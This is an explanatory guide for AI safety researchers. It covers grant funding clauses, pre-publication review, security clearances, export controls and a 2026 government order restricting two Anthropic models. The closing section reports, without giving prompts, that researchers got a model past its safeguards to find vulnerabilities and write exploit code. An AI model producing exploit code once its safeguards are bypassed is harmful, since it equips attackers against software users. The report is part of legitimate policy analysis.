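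Clause 5.4.1 forbids the recipient to spend the grant on lobbying, which includes attempts to influence legislation or regulation. Its exceptions are important for AI safety researchers, whose findings often bear on regulation. They can use the grant to give evidence to a parliamentary select committee, respond to a relevant public consultation, publish research that informs policy, or give the government independent, evidence-based advice in line with the grant's objectives. Campaigning for a new AI law would fall outside these exceptions. Because the ban applies only to the grant, the researchers can still campaign in their own time or with other money, provided that their accounts keep this separate from the grant.

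Clause 23.1.9 is more worrying because it puts the recipient in default if any director or employee "brings the Authority into disrepute" during the funding period. The clause isn't limited to people on the project or to misconduct, and it has no exception for research findings or academic criticism. It also lacks the requirement to act reasonably that appears in the provision on disreputable donors. In a university with 5,000 staff, one lecturer's newspaper article about government AI policy could theoretically put a safety grant in default.

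If the funder decides that a default "has or may have occurred", it can suspend payment, end the grant, or demand back some or all of what it has paid. The recipient gets a chance to fix the default only if the funder thinks it can be fixed. Disputes about withholding funds or ending the grant fall outside the agreement's internal complaints procedure, so the recipient might have to go to court.

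Clause 23.1.14 covers changes of control, such as a merger or the sale of more than half of a company's voting shares. A change is a default if, in the funder's reasonable opinion, it raises national security concerns. Universities rarely change hands, but a small research organisation that wants to join an AI company or take money from a foreign investor should talk to the funder first.

The funder may never need to allege a default, because clause 23.6 lets either side end the agreement for any reason with 30 working days' notice, or about six weeks. An earlier draft evidently allowed longer, since the letter still contains an instruction to replace "3 months" with "30 Working Days". The clause also lets the recipient leave if the funder changes the project drastically, but a university has more to lose from a sudden ending than a government department does.

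Governments want such powers for ordinary reasons. Ministers answer to Parliament for public money, and a department needs a way to stop a project that has failed or that it can no longer afford. AISI also depends on the goodwill of the researchers it funds, and would lose much of it if it ended a grant over an unwelcome paper. But clause 23.6 does not require AISI to explain why it is ending a grant. If it ended one soon after a critical paper, the team could not easily show that the paper was the reason, and other grant-holders might become more cautious even if it was not.

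### If a £600,000 grant ends in month seven

Suppose a university wins £600,000 for a 12-month project and spends £50,000 a month. AISI recommends four to six months for projects it funds directly, but doesn't treat that as a strict limit. Each month, £35,000 goes on salaries, £7,000 on overheads (at the standard rate of 20% of labour costs in AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*), and £8,000 on computing and travel.

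In the middle of month six, the funder gives 30 working days' notice, and the grant ends on the last day of month seven. The university can claim £350,000 for those seven months and loses the £250,000 for the other five.

By then it will not have received the full £350,000. The university has to spend the money before it can claim it. It submits each claim by the tenth working day of the following month, and the funder pays within 30 days of approving the claim. Even if the funder approves every claim immediately, the money for month five may not arrive until the middle of month seven. When the grant ends, the university could have spent £350,000 and received £250,000. It would have to cover the other £100,000 itself until the last two payments arrive. The template sets no deadline for approving a claim, so those payments could come later still.

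The university can stop buying computing time, but it still employs the researchers. If it gives them three months' notice on the day it receives its own notice, they leave in the middle of month nine, and it pays £52,500 in salaries after the grant has ended. If their contracts guarantee employment until month 12, it pays £175,000. Under clause 23.8, the funder will not pay for ending anyone's employment. AISI's cost guidance also excludes contingency funds, so the university can't include a reserve for this in its budget.

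A default could cost much more, because the funder could demand all its money back within 30 days.

| | Six weeks' notice, staff leave in month nine | Six weeks' notice, staff stay until month 12 | Default with full repayment, staff stay until month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant the university keeps | £350,000 | £350,000 | £0 |
| Grant it loses | £250,000 | £250,000 | £600,000 |
| Cost it must carry | £52,500 | £175,000 | £525,000 |

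These figures leave out any redundancy pay and the overheads that continue after month seven, such as rent. In all three cases the state keeps its licence to use the work from those seven months.

A large university could absorb £175,000, though its finance office might then discourage the team from applying again. The same amount could force a non-profit with eight staff to close. A small organisation can therefore be much less free than a large one to act against the funder's wishes, even under the same agreement.

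A grant can also end because a researcher changes jobs. The agreement is with the university, and AISI told applicants it would terminate the agreement if they moved to another university.

### How other grants compare

AISI's earlier Systemic Safety grants, for research on protecting society and infrastructure from AI risks, favoured openness more. AISI ran the scheme with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, and awarded the grants on UKRI's standard terms. According to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, recipients own their intellectual property but must make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public. They must also release any software under an open-source licence, unless UKRI agrees otherwise in writing.

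Researchers on a Systemic Safety grant could therefore cite a duty to publish if an official wanted to suppress a result. Alignment Project researchers are allowed to publish but not required to. The drawback of the duty is that a Systemic Safety team that builds something dangerous needs UKRI's written agreement to keep the code private, while an Alignment Project team does not.

Under the Systemic Safety grants, AISI and UKRI can suspend payments if they find a team's progress unacceptable or if the team doesn't follow UKRI's "trusted research" guidance on international collaboration. Applicants to the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund should check their own grant funding agreement for the clauses described above.

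The state can ask for more when it buys research under a contract. ARIA's *Research Agreement* (2024) describes the work as "carried out at the direction of and for the benefit of ARIA's programmes". ARIA's payment covers a licence to the results and discounted prices for government bodies. The agreement provides for the contractor to transfer some other rights outright.

In the United States, the general rules for federal grants have long given the government a royalty-free and irrevocable right to publish or use copyrighted work it has funded, and to authorise others to do so. This resembles the British licence but covers only "federal purposes", which would not obviously include selling the work commercially. The researchers' own freedom to publish depends on the terms of their award, including any clause like the Pentagon's ban on unapproved disclosure.

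An American private award can be much simpler. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) offers money either as a gift with a short letter or as a grant with a signed agreement covering matters such as intellectual property. A simple letter doesn't guarantee continued funding, though, because Schmidt Sciences pays for multi-year projects one year at a time and bases each renewal on the team's progress.

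### Clauses worth negotiating

AISI describes the Alignment Project agreement as "typically not negotiable". AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives successful applicants only two weeks to sign, so a university that waits for the final document will have little time to ask for changes. It is better to send the published template to the university's lawyers when the team makes the shortlist, and to raise any problems during the three or four weeks when the team is revising its proposal with AISI.

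Officials have room to agree to changes, because the Cabinet Office's *Model grant funding agreement* guidance tells departments that they don't have to use the model and should use it flexibly. AISI could also leave the standard terms as they are and put a special condition in the letter, which takes precedence over them. A reassuring email from the research sponsor is a poor substitute, because a variation is valid only if both sides sign it.

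| Clause | Change to request |
|---|---|
| 12.1, confidentiality | Cover only information that the funder supplies and marks as confidential. Confirm that the team may publish findings from joint work. |
| 18.3, assets | Exclude data, software and other research results. |
| 17.3, state licence | Cover only material from the funded project. Limit its use to AI safety and security research, and require the funder to consult the team before publishing anything hazardous. |
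| 2.4, changes of scope | Require the recipient's agreement, which it may not unreasonably refuse, as ARIA does. |
| 3.5 and 23.1.6, other funders | Name the team's existing donors as acceptable, and require a reason for refusing a new one. |
| 23.1.9, disrepute | Cover only serious misconduct by project staff, and exclude research findings and academic comment. |
| 23.6, ending the grant | Restore three months' notice, and have the funder pay salaries that the university can't avoid. |

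AISI is unlikely to accept all of these. A team that will work closely with AISI staff should ask for the confidentiality change first, because without it the funder may be able to block a paper. This change should also be among the easiest to get, since AISI can still protect its secrets by marking them. A small organisation that will work mostly alone may have more reason to press for a longer notice period. If AISI refuses, the organisation can reduce its risk by hiring people on contracts it can end at six weeks' notice, though this shifts the risk to the researchers and may put off good candidates.

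## Agreeing to review before publication

Funders use "review" to mean anything from receiving a courtesy copy of a paper to holding a veto over it. Before accepting a review clause, researchers should find out which of four duties it imposes. The terms below are typical, but agreements vary.

| Kind of review | What the researchers must do | Usual time limit | Who decides what appears | Appeal |
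|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Send a copy | None, or a few days | The researchers | Not needed |
| Comment | Send a draft and consider the reply | 30 to 60 days | The researchers | Not needed |
| Deletion of named confidential items | Remove items that fit a definition in the agreement | 30 to 60 days | The reviewer, within the definition | The agreement's disputes procedure, then the courts |
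| Approval | Wait for written permission | Often none | The reviewer | Often only the courts |

Researchers may find it hard to ignore comments from a reviewer who will also decide next year's funding. How much a deletion clause lets the reviewer remove depends on how it defines "confidential information". If the definition includes anything derived from what the funder supplied, as in the Alignment Project template, the reviewer may be able to delete a paper's main result. Requiring approval is the most restrictive arrangement, especially without a deadline. Under the Pentagon's standard clause, for example, an official can block a paper by not replying.

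Pre-publication review is fairer when the reviewer has to go to court to enforce a disputed deletion. The US Justice Department follows this approach with its own staff, under a rule reproduced in the Legal Information Institute's *28 CFR 17.18*. An employee who rejects a requested deletion can tell the department that they intend to publish anyway. The department then has 30 working days to ask a court to forbid publication, and the employee must keep the disputed information private until any case is over.

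### The lifelong duty of people who have seen secrets

Review clauses in grants and contracts usually cover only the funded work, but people who take part in secret work can have a lifelong duty to seek review before they publish.

Anyone with a US security clearance must keep classified information secret for as long as it stays classified. The duty to submit manuscripts for review before publication comes mainly with access to sensitive compartmented information, which is classified information, mostly about intelligence, with extra controls. In the late 1980s GAO, Congress's audit agency, testified that since 1981 this access had required federal employees to sign an agreement to lifetime review. President Reagan had suspended a broader review requirement in 1984, but this made little difference because employees still had to sign the agreement.

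The duty can bind contractors too. According to the CIA's *Keeping Secrets Safe*, the agency's review board checks what current and former staff and contractors write before they share it with publishers, blog subscribers or co-authors. An academic under this duty has to submit a draft for review before showing it to a colleague.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. He later published *Decent Interval*, a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam, without submitting the manuscript. The government conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information, but Snepp lost. The Court held that, whatever the book contained, he had broken a duty of trust by denying the CIA a chance to check it. He had to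 give up all his profits, including about $60,000 in advances, and submit his future writing for review.

The majority reasoned that a former agent can't always tell which details are harmful, because the agency knows more about what might expose a source. It also said that if Snepp had submitted the book and the two sides had disagreed about a deletion, the CIA would have had to seek an injunction against publication. Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by two colleagues, dissented. He argued that the contract was meant to protect classified information, that the book had disclosed none, and that no law authorised the Court to take the profits.

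Whether an AI researcher has to submit later papers for review depends more on the wording of the agreement than on the length of the job. Suppose a computer scientist spends six months on classified tests and returns to a university. Five years later, using only public data, she writes a paper on how well a public model can plan cyberattacks. If her agreement covers the subject, she has to submit the paper for review, and her co-authors have to wait. Snepp's agreement covered "intelligence activities generally", which could include much work on AI and cybersecurity.

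Government researchers may also have to sign agreements about unclassified information. The Office of Personnel Management's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026) proposed a form for federal employees that covered internal operations and unpublished material about pending decisions. Agencies could choose whether to use it, and the office said the form created no new restrictions. Protect Democracy (2026) and other groups replied that employees would censor themselves because they couldn't tell what the form covered, and that its restrictions would last for five years after they left. Scott (2026) reported in *Over 31,000 Public Comments Later, Federal Employee Disclosure Form Still Draws Criticism* that the administration received more than 31,000 comments and changed the form significantly but did not abandon it. In November, Wagner (2026) reported in *OPM's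 plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge* that a bill in Congress would stop agencies from spending money on the plan.

Anyone who takes a job at CAISI should therefore ask for the current form and check that it preserves the right to report wrongdoing. Wagner (2026) reported in *Watchdog* that nondisclosure agreements at the National Security Agency (NSA) did not comply with whistleblower law.

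### Cryptography and voluntary review

In the 1970s, university computer scientists began to publish strong new encryption methods in a field that the NSA had largely had to itself. The agency feared that their papers would lead foreign governments to adopt codes it couldn't break, or would expose weaknesses in American codes.

Much of the academic work depended on the National Science Foundation (NSF). *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that in 1975 the NSA tried to stop the foundation's cryptography grants by claiming that it alone could fund such research. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for the claim. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an NSF official agreed in 1977, as a compromise, to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. The foundation kept the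 final decision and said it would not accept a negative recommendation without reasons.

In the same year, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at a forthcoming symposium might break arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, and a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers. Stanford's lawyers had told one student that the university would pay to defend a professor in court but might not do so for a student.

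The dispute reached individual grants in 1980, when Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA encryption method, applied to the NSF for funding. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wrote that publishing the probable results would harm national security, and suggested that they ask the NSA for money. The NSF decided to fund Adleman's work itself, but required him to tell the foundation immediately about any result that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it.

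Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this clause. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, and it thought this was enough. After negotiations, Rivest received a grant in September 1981 with wording that MIT accepted.

Meanwhile, at Inman's request, the American Council on Education had convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had not sought clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy the NSA needed.

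It proposed a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the NSA would promptly suggest any changes, with reasons "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser, but could ignore that opinion too. George Davida, a member of the group that proposed the trial, opposed even a voluntary one because he expected it to lead to compulsory review.

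By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the scheme. It raised security concerns about two of them, and both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. But Pierce judged the system a failure, quoting a verdict that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. One scientist had turned down an NSF grant for fear of NSA control. Both accounts may be right if most of the papers came from a few willing institutions such as MIT. The NSA was also dissatisfied because it feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. The dispute continued, and the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) listed review clauses in university grants among its causes.

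The scheme suggests that when a paper raises a problem, authors will often agree to a change even when no one can force them to. MIT's experience also suggests that a university can negotiate better terms than a 60-day hold. But cryptography was an unusually favourable case. Wallerstein pointed out that the field had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the NSA had deep expertise because it used cryptography in its own work. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI development. They often post papers online as soon as they finish them, so a reviewer can't count on having the months that journal publication would take.

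### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers.

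The board thought the central finding was important for public health, because nobody had known whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals. It also feared that someone could use the details to make a dangerous strain, so in December it recommended that the journals publish the papers without them. The recommendation wasn't binding, but the NIH agreed with it and both journals held off publishing the papers, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

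The board had expected that scientists with a legitimate need would receive the missing details privately. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing them this way. American and Dutch export controls were among the obstacles.

Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that they could improve the monitoring of flu viruses, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's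 paper gave directly usable information. They also doubted that the benefits would come soon, because existing monitoring couldn't detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to produce the reversal. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) describes his leaked letter, which also said that the board had only postponed the problem, because Fouchier had already found another mutation and left it out of the manuscript. If Osterholm was right, officials used the review to get a paper published, which shows that they can press a panel to support publication as well as to oppose it.

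The NIH accepted the board's advice on 20 April (CIDRAP News, *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, 2012), but Fouchier still needed a Dutch export licence. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, six months after the board asked for deletions.

The review began too late, after the teams had finished their experiments. The board itself said that funders and scientists should manage such risks early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready. The case also shows that deleting details from a paper is of limited use without a safe way to share them with the people who need them.

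AI safety researchers may find that second problem easier to solve. A team that discovers a way around a commercial model's safeguards can tell the company, which can often change the model within weeks. Nobody can update a virus in the wild or an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But deletion probably delays others less in AI. Working with H5N1 takes a high-containment laboratory and rare skills, whereas another team may be able to reproduce an AI result in an afternoon on a rented computer.

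### Publication without government money

American researchers who have signed no review agreement are in a much stronger position than Snepp. Courts presume that a government order forbidding publication in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that this presumption is hard to overcome. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

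In 1979 a federal court in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced the information together without access to classified documents. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it exists, or "born secret" as lawyers call it, even if a private citizen worked it out. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the magazine then ran the article. Because no higher court ruled on the ban, the case doesn't bind other courts.

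The Atomic Energy Act could still affect an AI safety team that has only private funding. If the team tests whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, a good answer from the model could be classified under the Act. The team should get legal advice before running the test, because by the time it has a paper to review, it may already hold information it isn't allowed to share.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 takes effect only when someone applies for a patent, so a researcher who just publishes papers is unlikely to encounter it. George Davida, the dissenter in the study group, applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. The Patent Office ordered him to keep the device secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason, end date or route of appeal, though the Act provides for compensation. The office withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

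Officials have also tried to use export law to restrict publication. In a non-binding 1978 memorandum, the Justice Department advised that using the arms export rules to restrain private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. In the 1990s a federal court in California agreed with Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, that the licensing rules restrained his speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court.

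These protections are much weaker for a researcher who has accepted a review clause. Pierce notes that a contract or a government job can justify a restraint that the state could not otherwise impose. By signing, the researcher may therefore give up a right that officials would have struggled to take away.

### Proposals to screen AI research

Some AI safety researchers want the state to control dangerous AI research whoever pays for it. Mark and Scher examine a scheme, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, that would let government agencies classify research methods developed outside government. They call research classification a sound policy but expect courts to treat it as a prior restraint. Congress would have to pass a law, and the government would need hard evidence of imminent harm, which Mark and Scher thought it lacked in September 2025. They also expect the First Amendment to protect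 university research more strongly than company research.

In their view, a licensing system for releasing AI models would have a better chance in court. It would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judges, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Research reviewers could adopt the same safeguards voluntarily.

In a 2026 paper, Scher considers how countries could verify an international halt to the development of more capable AI. The 28 possible mechanisms include requiring some researchers to register their plans and submit their results before publication, with automated classifiers to speed up the checks. The restrictions would mainly target research that advances AI capabilities, though Scher does not define their exact scope. Safety researchers often study how training changes a model's behaviour, so some would probably have to submit their work too. Scher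 warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate research.

Neither paper describes current policy. If a government adopted such a scheme, it would face objections like those Protect Democracy raised against the draft form for federal employees. Vague categories let officials favour the views they like, and people who can't tell what the rules allow tend to say less than they could.

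### When review is worth accepting

Some results help attackers more than defenders, and this is the best reason to accept review. Suppose a team finds an easy way to strip the safeguards from popular open-weight models. Anyone could use the method as soon as it was published, and the developers couldn't fix the copies already downloaded. Policymakers need to know that the safeguards are easy to remove, but they don't need the method. The team may also misjudge the danger, since its members want to publish and may not know, as an intelligence official might, that a terrorist group is looking for this method.

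Few papers are dangerous to publish. The NSA found a problem in about one in 23 cryptography papers, even though it considered the field unusually sensitive. A reviewer who holds every paper to catch the rare dangerous one delays all the others. Delays do serious harm in AI, because a company may replace a model before a paper about it appears. A 60-day hold can also make a doctoral student miss a conference deadline and wait months for the next one.

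Self-censorship is harder to measure, since nobody counts the papers researchers decide not to write. The scientist who refused the NSF grant is one example, but a few such cases don't show how common the problem was. The people with the most reason to be cautious are often those in insecure positions, such as students and researchers on short contracts or visas.

Officials may also use review to avoid embarrassment. If a paper exposes a flaw in a government test, the agency behind the test could object that the paper would help developers cheat. That might be true, but blocking the paper would also spare the agency embarrassment, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which reason mattered more.

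For most projects, a short comment period provides the main benefit of review with a tolerable burden. Officials can point out a danger that the team has missed, and most researchers will act on a specific, credible warning. A comment period is not enough if the team wrongly rejects a warning. A team that studies how models could help people make pathogens might therefore reasonably accept a narrow deletion clause. An approval clause goes further than this risk requires, because it also lets the reviewer block papers that pose no danger.

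### Terms that limit the harm

If a funder insists on the power to require deletions, a university could propose wording such as this:

> The researchers will send each paper to the funder at least 30 days before publication. Within 30 days of receiving it, the funder may require the researchers to remove specific passages that (a) contain classified information, (b) contain information that the funder supplied and marked as confidential, or (c) would give substantial practical help to someone seeking to cause mass casualties or disable critical infrastructure. The funder will explain in writing which ground applies to each passage, and why. If the funder does not do so in time, the researchers may publish.

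The review period should start on the day the funder receives the paper, not on the day an official decides the submission is complete. The agreement could allow one extension for a difficult case. It should also specify whether the clause covers talks, code and conference submissions, because a team may need to send an abstract months before the full paper is finished.

The agreement has to list every ground for objection, because a phrase such as "or is otherwise sensitive" would let the reviewer object to criticism of the funder or its policies. If the reviewer gives reasons in writing, a weak objection is harder to sustain and the researchers have something to challenge. If the reasons are classified, the reviewer can at least identify the passage and the agency that classified it. The researchers should also be free to say in the paper that they have removed something, so that readers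 don't assume the account is complete.

For ground (c), the parties could agree on a small appeal panel with technical expertise. The study group's committee of five is a useful model because the NSA chose only a minority of its members. The panel would need its own deadline, perhaps two weeks.

The team and the funder should discuss the likely hazards before the work begins. They can agree which experiments might produce dangerous details, who will receive those details privately, and which parts of the project need no review. An American university should also show the review clause to its export office before signing, because the project could lose its fundamental-research status if the funder can require deletions.

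## Checking who may work on the project: clearances, nationality and export controls

Security clearances and export controls can both exclude people from a project, but not always the same people. A Chinese citizen with permanent residence in the United States can't normally get an American clearance, but can receive technology that the team might need a licence to share with a visiting Chinese student.

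### Clearance levels and conditions

Researchers can't apply for a clearance on their own. A government body or an approved employer has to sponsor them for a particular role, so they can't get cleared in advance to strengthen a grant application.

| Level | What it is for | Usual condition |
|---|---|---|
| UK Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Ordinary government work | Checks on identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record |
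| UK Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | Work close to people, places or material that terrorists might target | About 3 years' residence in Britain |
| UK Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET information | About 5 years' residence |
| UK Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to TOP SECRET information | About 10 years' residence |
| US Secret | Information whose disclosure could seriously damage national security | US citizenship |
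| US Top Secret | Information whose disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage | US citizenship and a deeper investigation |

The British residence periods are guidelines, and a department can accept less if it has another way to check someone's background. British citizens can also fall short of them, such as a researcher who has just returned from eight years at an American university. Foreign citizens who have lived in Britain long enough can often get SC clearance, though departments reserve some sensitive posts for British nationals. The American rule is stricter, and a non-citizen with rare expertise can get at most a limited authorisation to see specified information classified no higher than Secret.

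AISI requires most recruits to pass a criminal record check and meet the baseline standard, and it strongly prefers people who could pass the counter-terrorist check. If a role needs a higher level, AISI states this in the job notice. Some posts outside government require higher clearance. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has advertised a 12-month software post that requires eligibility for SC clearance and, until June 2026, a two-year post that requires eligibility for DV.

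CAISI is part of a federal agency, and federal agencies normally hire only US citizens as permanent staff. Federal job notices list a post's required clearance separately from its sensitivity. Applicants should read both entries, because a sensitive post can involve a background investigation without giving access to classified information. The clearance level matters most to people who will test models, since CAISI's agreements with AI companies allow testing in classified environments.

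Vetting can take up much of a short project. Britain's vetting service has aimed to finish most SC checks in about 25 days and most DV checks in about 95, but has missed these targets during backlogs. American cases have tended to take longer. In late 2024 contractors' staff typically waited four to five months for a Secret clearance and about eight months for Top Secret. An eight-month wait would leave four months of a 12-month grant for the classified work. Backlogs vary, and people who have lived in several countries often wait longer, so a team should ask its sponsor for a current estimate before setting a start date.

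### How nationality rules divide a team

Many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites figures from the think tank MacroPolo showing that more than two-thirds of the top-tier AI researchers working in the country trained abroad, and that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading AI companies are foreign-born.

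Neither figure gives the share who would fail a citizenship test, because many people who were born or trained abroad have since become American citizens. Even so, a citizens-only rule would probably split most sizeable teams. Consider an invented team of five at an American university:

| Team member | US clearance | Technology on the export control list |
|---|---|---|
| Professor, born in India, now a US citizen | Can apply | No licence needed |
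| Postdoctoral researcher, US citizen | Can apply | No licence needed |
| Engineer, Iranian citizen with US permanent residence | Not eligible | No licence needed |
| Doctoral student, Chinese citizen on a student visa | Not eligible | May need a licence |
| Doctoral student, British citizen on a student visa | Not eligible | May need a licence, but less often |

If the funder requires clearances, the engineer and both students have to leave that part of the project. The professor can then read the classified results but can't discuss them with the student who designed the experiment, and the student can't put them in a thesis. If the postdoctoral researcher takes another job, only the professor can continue until a replacement is cleared, which may take months.

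### Deemed exports

Export controls can divide the same team even when none of the information is secret, because showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can be a deemed export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, technology can be released in conversation, in writing, or through inspection of an item that reveals it. Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples, so an ordinary laboratory meeting could qualify.

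The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. It also exempts "protected individuals" under immigration law, a group that includes many refugees, according to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*. Everyone else is classified by their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The separate rules on military technology count every country where the person holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residence. A researcher who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen would therefore count as Canadian under the ordinary rules, but as both Chinese and Canadian under the military ones.

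American export controls also apply to technology after it leaves the United States. If a London laboratory receives controlled American technology and shows it to an Indian colleague, US law may treat this as a re-export to India. A British team funded by AISI may therefore need an American licence.

Giving someone the password to a file can need a licence if releasing the file itself would. Sending or storing unclassified technology in encrypted form is not an export if the encryption meets the required standard, nobody else holds the key, and the team doesn't deliberately store the file in a country under a US arms embargo. A team can therefore keep an encrypted backup in a country not under such an embargo, but it has to check the rules before giving a foreign colleague the key.

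### Model weights and access to a model

How these rules apply to an AI model depends on what the researcher receives. The regulations generally don't cover open-weight models, but unpublished weights are more sensitive. Someone who has the weights and the model's architecture has the whole working model and can copy it, retrain it or remove its safeguards. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology.

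The November 2026 rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule also removed the control list's specific entry for model weights, 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Without that entry, unpublished weights will usually need a licence only for embargoed countries, certain users and certain uses, or if the Commerce Department has imposed a special requirement. Source code and unpublished documents on how to train a model need a separate check.

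A researcher who uses a model over the internet sees only its answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

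The Commerce Department's best counter-argument is probably that someone with enough access to a model could transfer part of what its weights contain through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a vast number of questions. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained the information needed to make a controlled item. Neither argument would easily justify requiring a licence for every question a foreign student asks. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress in June 2026, would expressly give the department power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that its sponsors doubted the department already had that power.

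The November rule restricts some remote access to computing power. It covers data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This restriction does not cover a Chinese student using a chatbot in Boston.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The department tested the limits of these rules on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and offered Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

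At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could have access to either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it closed both models to everyone.

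The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security reports that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

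The second ground fit poorly because the order applied to citizens of every foreign country. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it that way, and thought the department's treatment of access to a model as an export was also new. But the firm accepted that the models' reported ability to help with cyberattacks gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

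Officials gave few reasons at the time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. It later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With certain prompts, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it.

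Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow and did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders could repeat its comparison with other models if they had the Amazon report.

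S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional hearing in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He also said that "is informed" letters do not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

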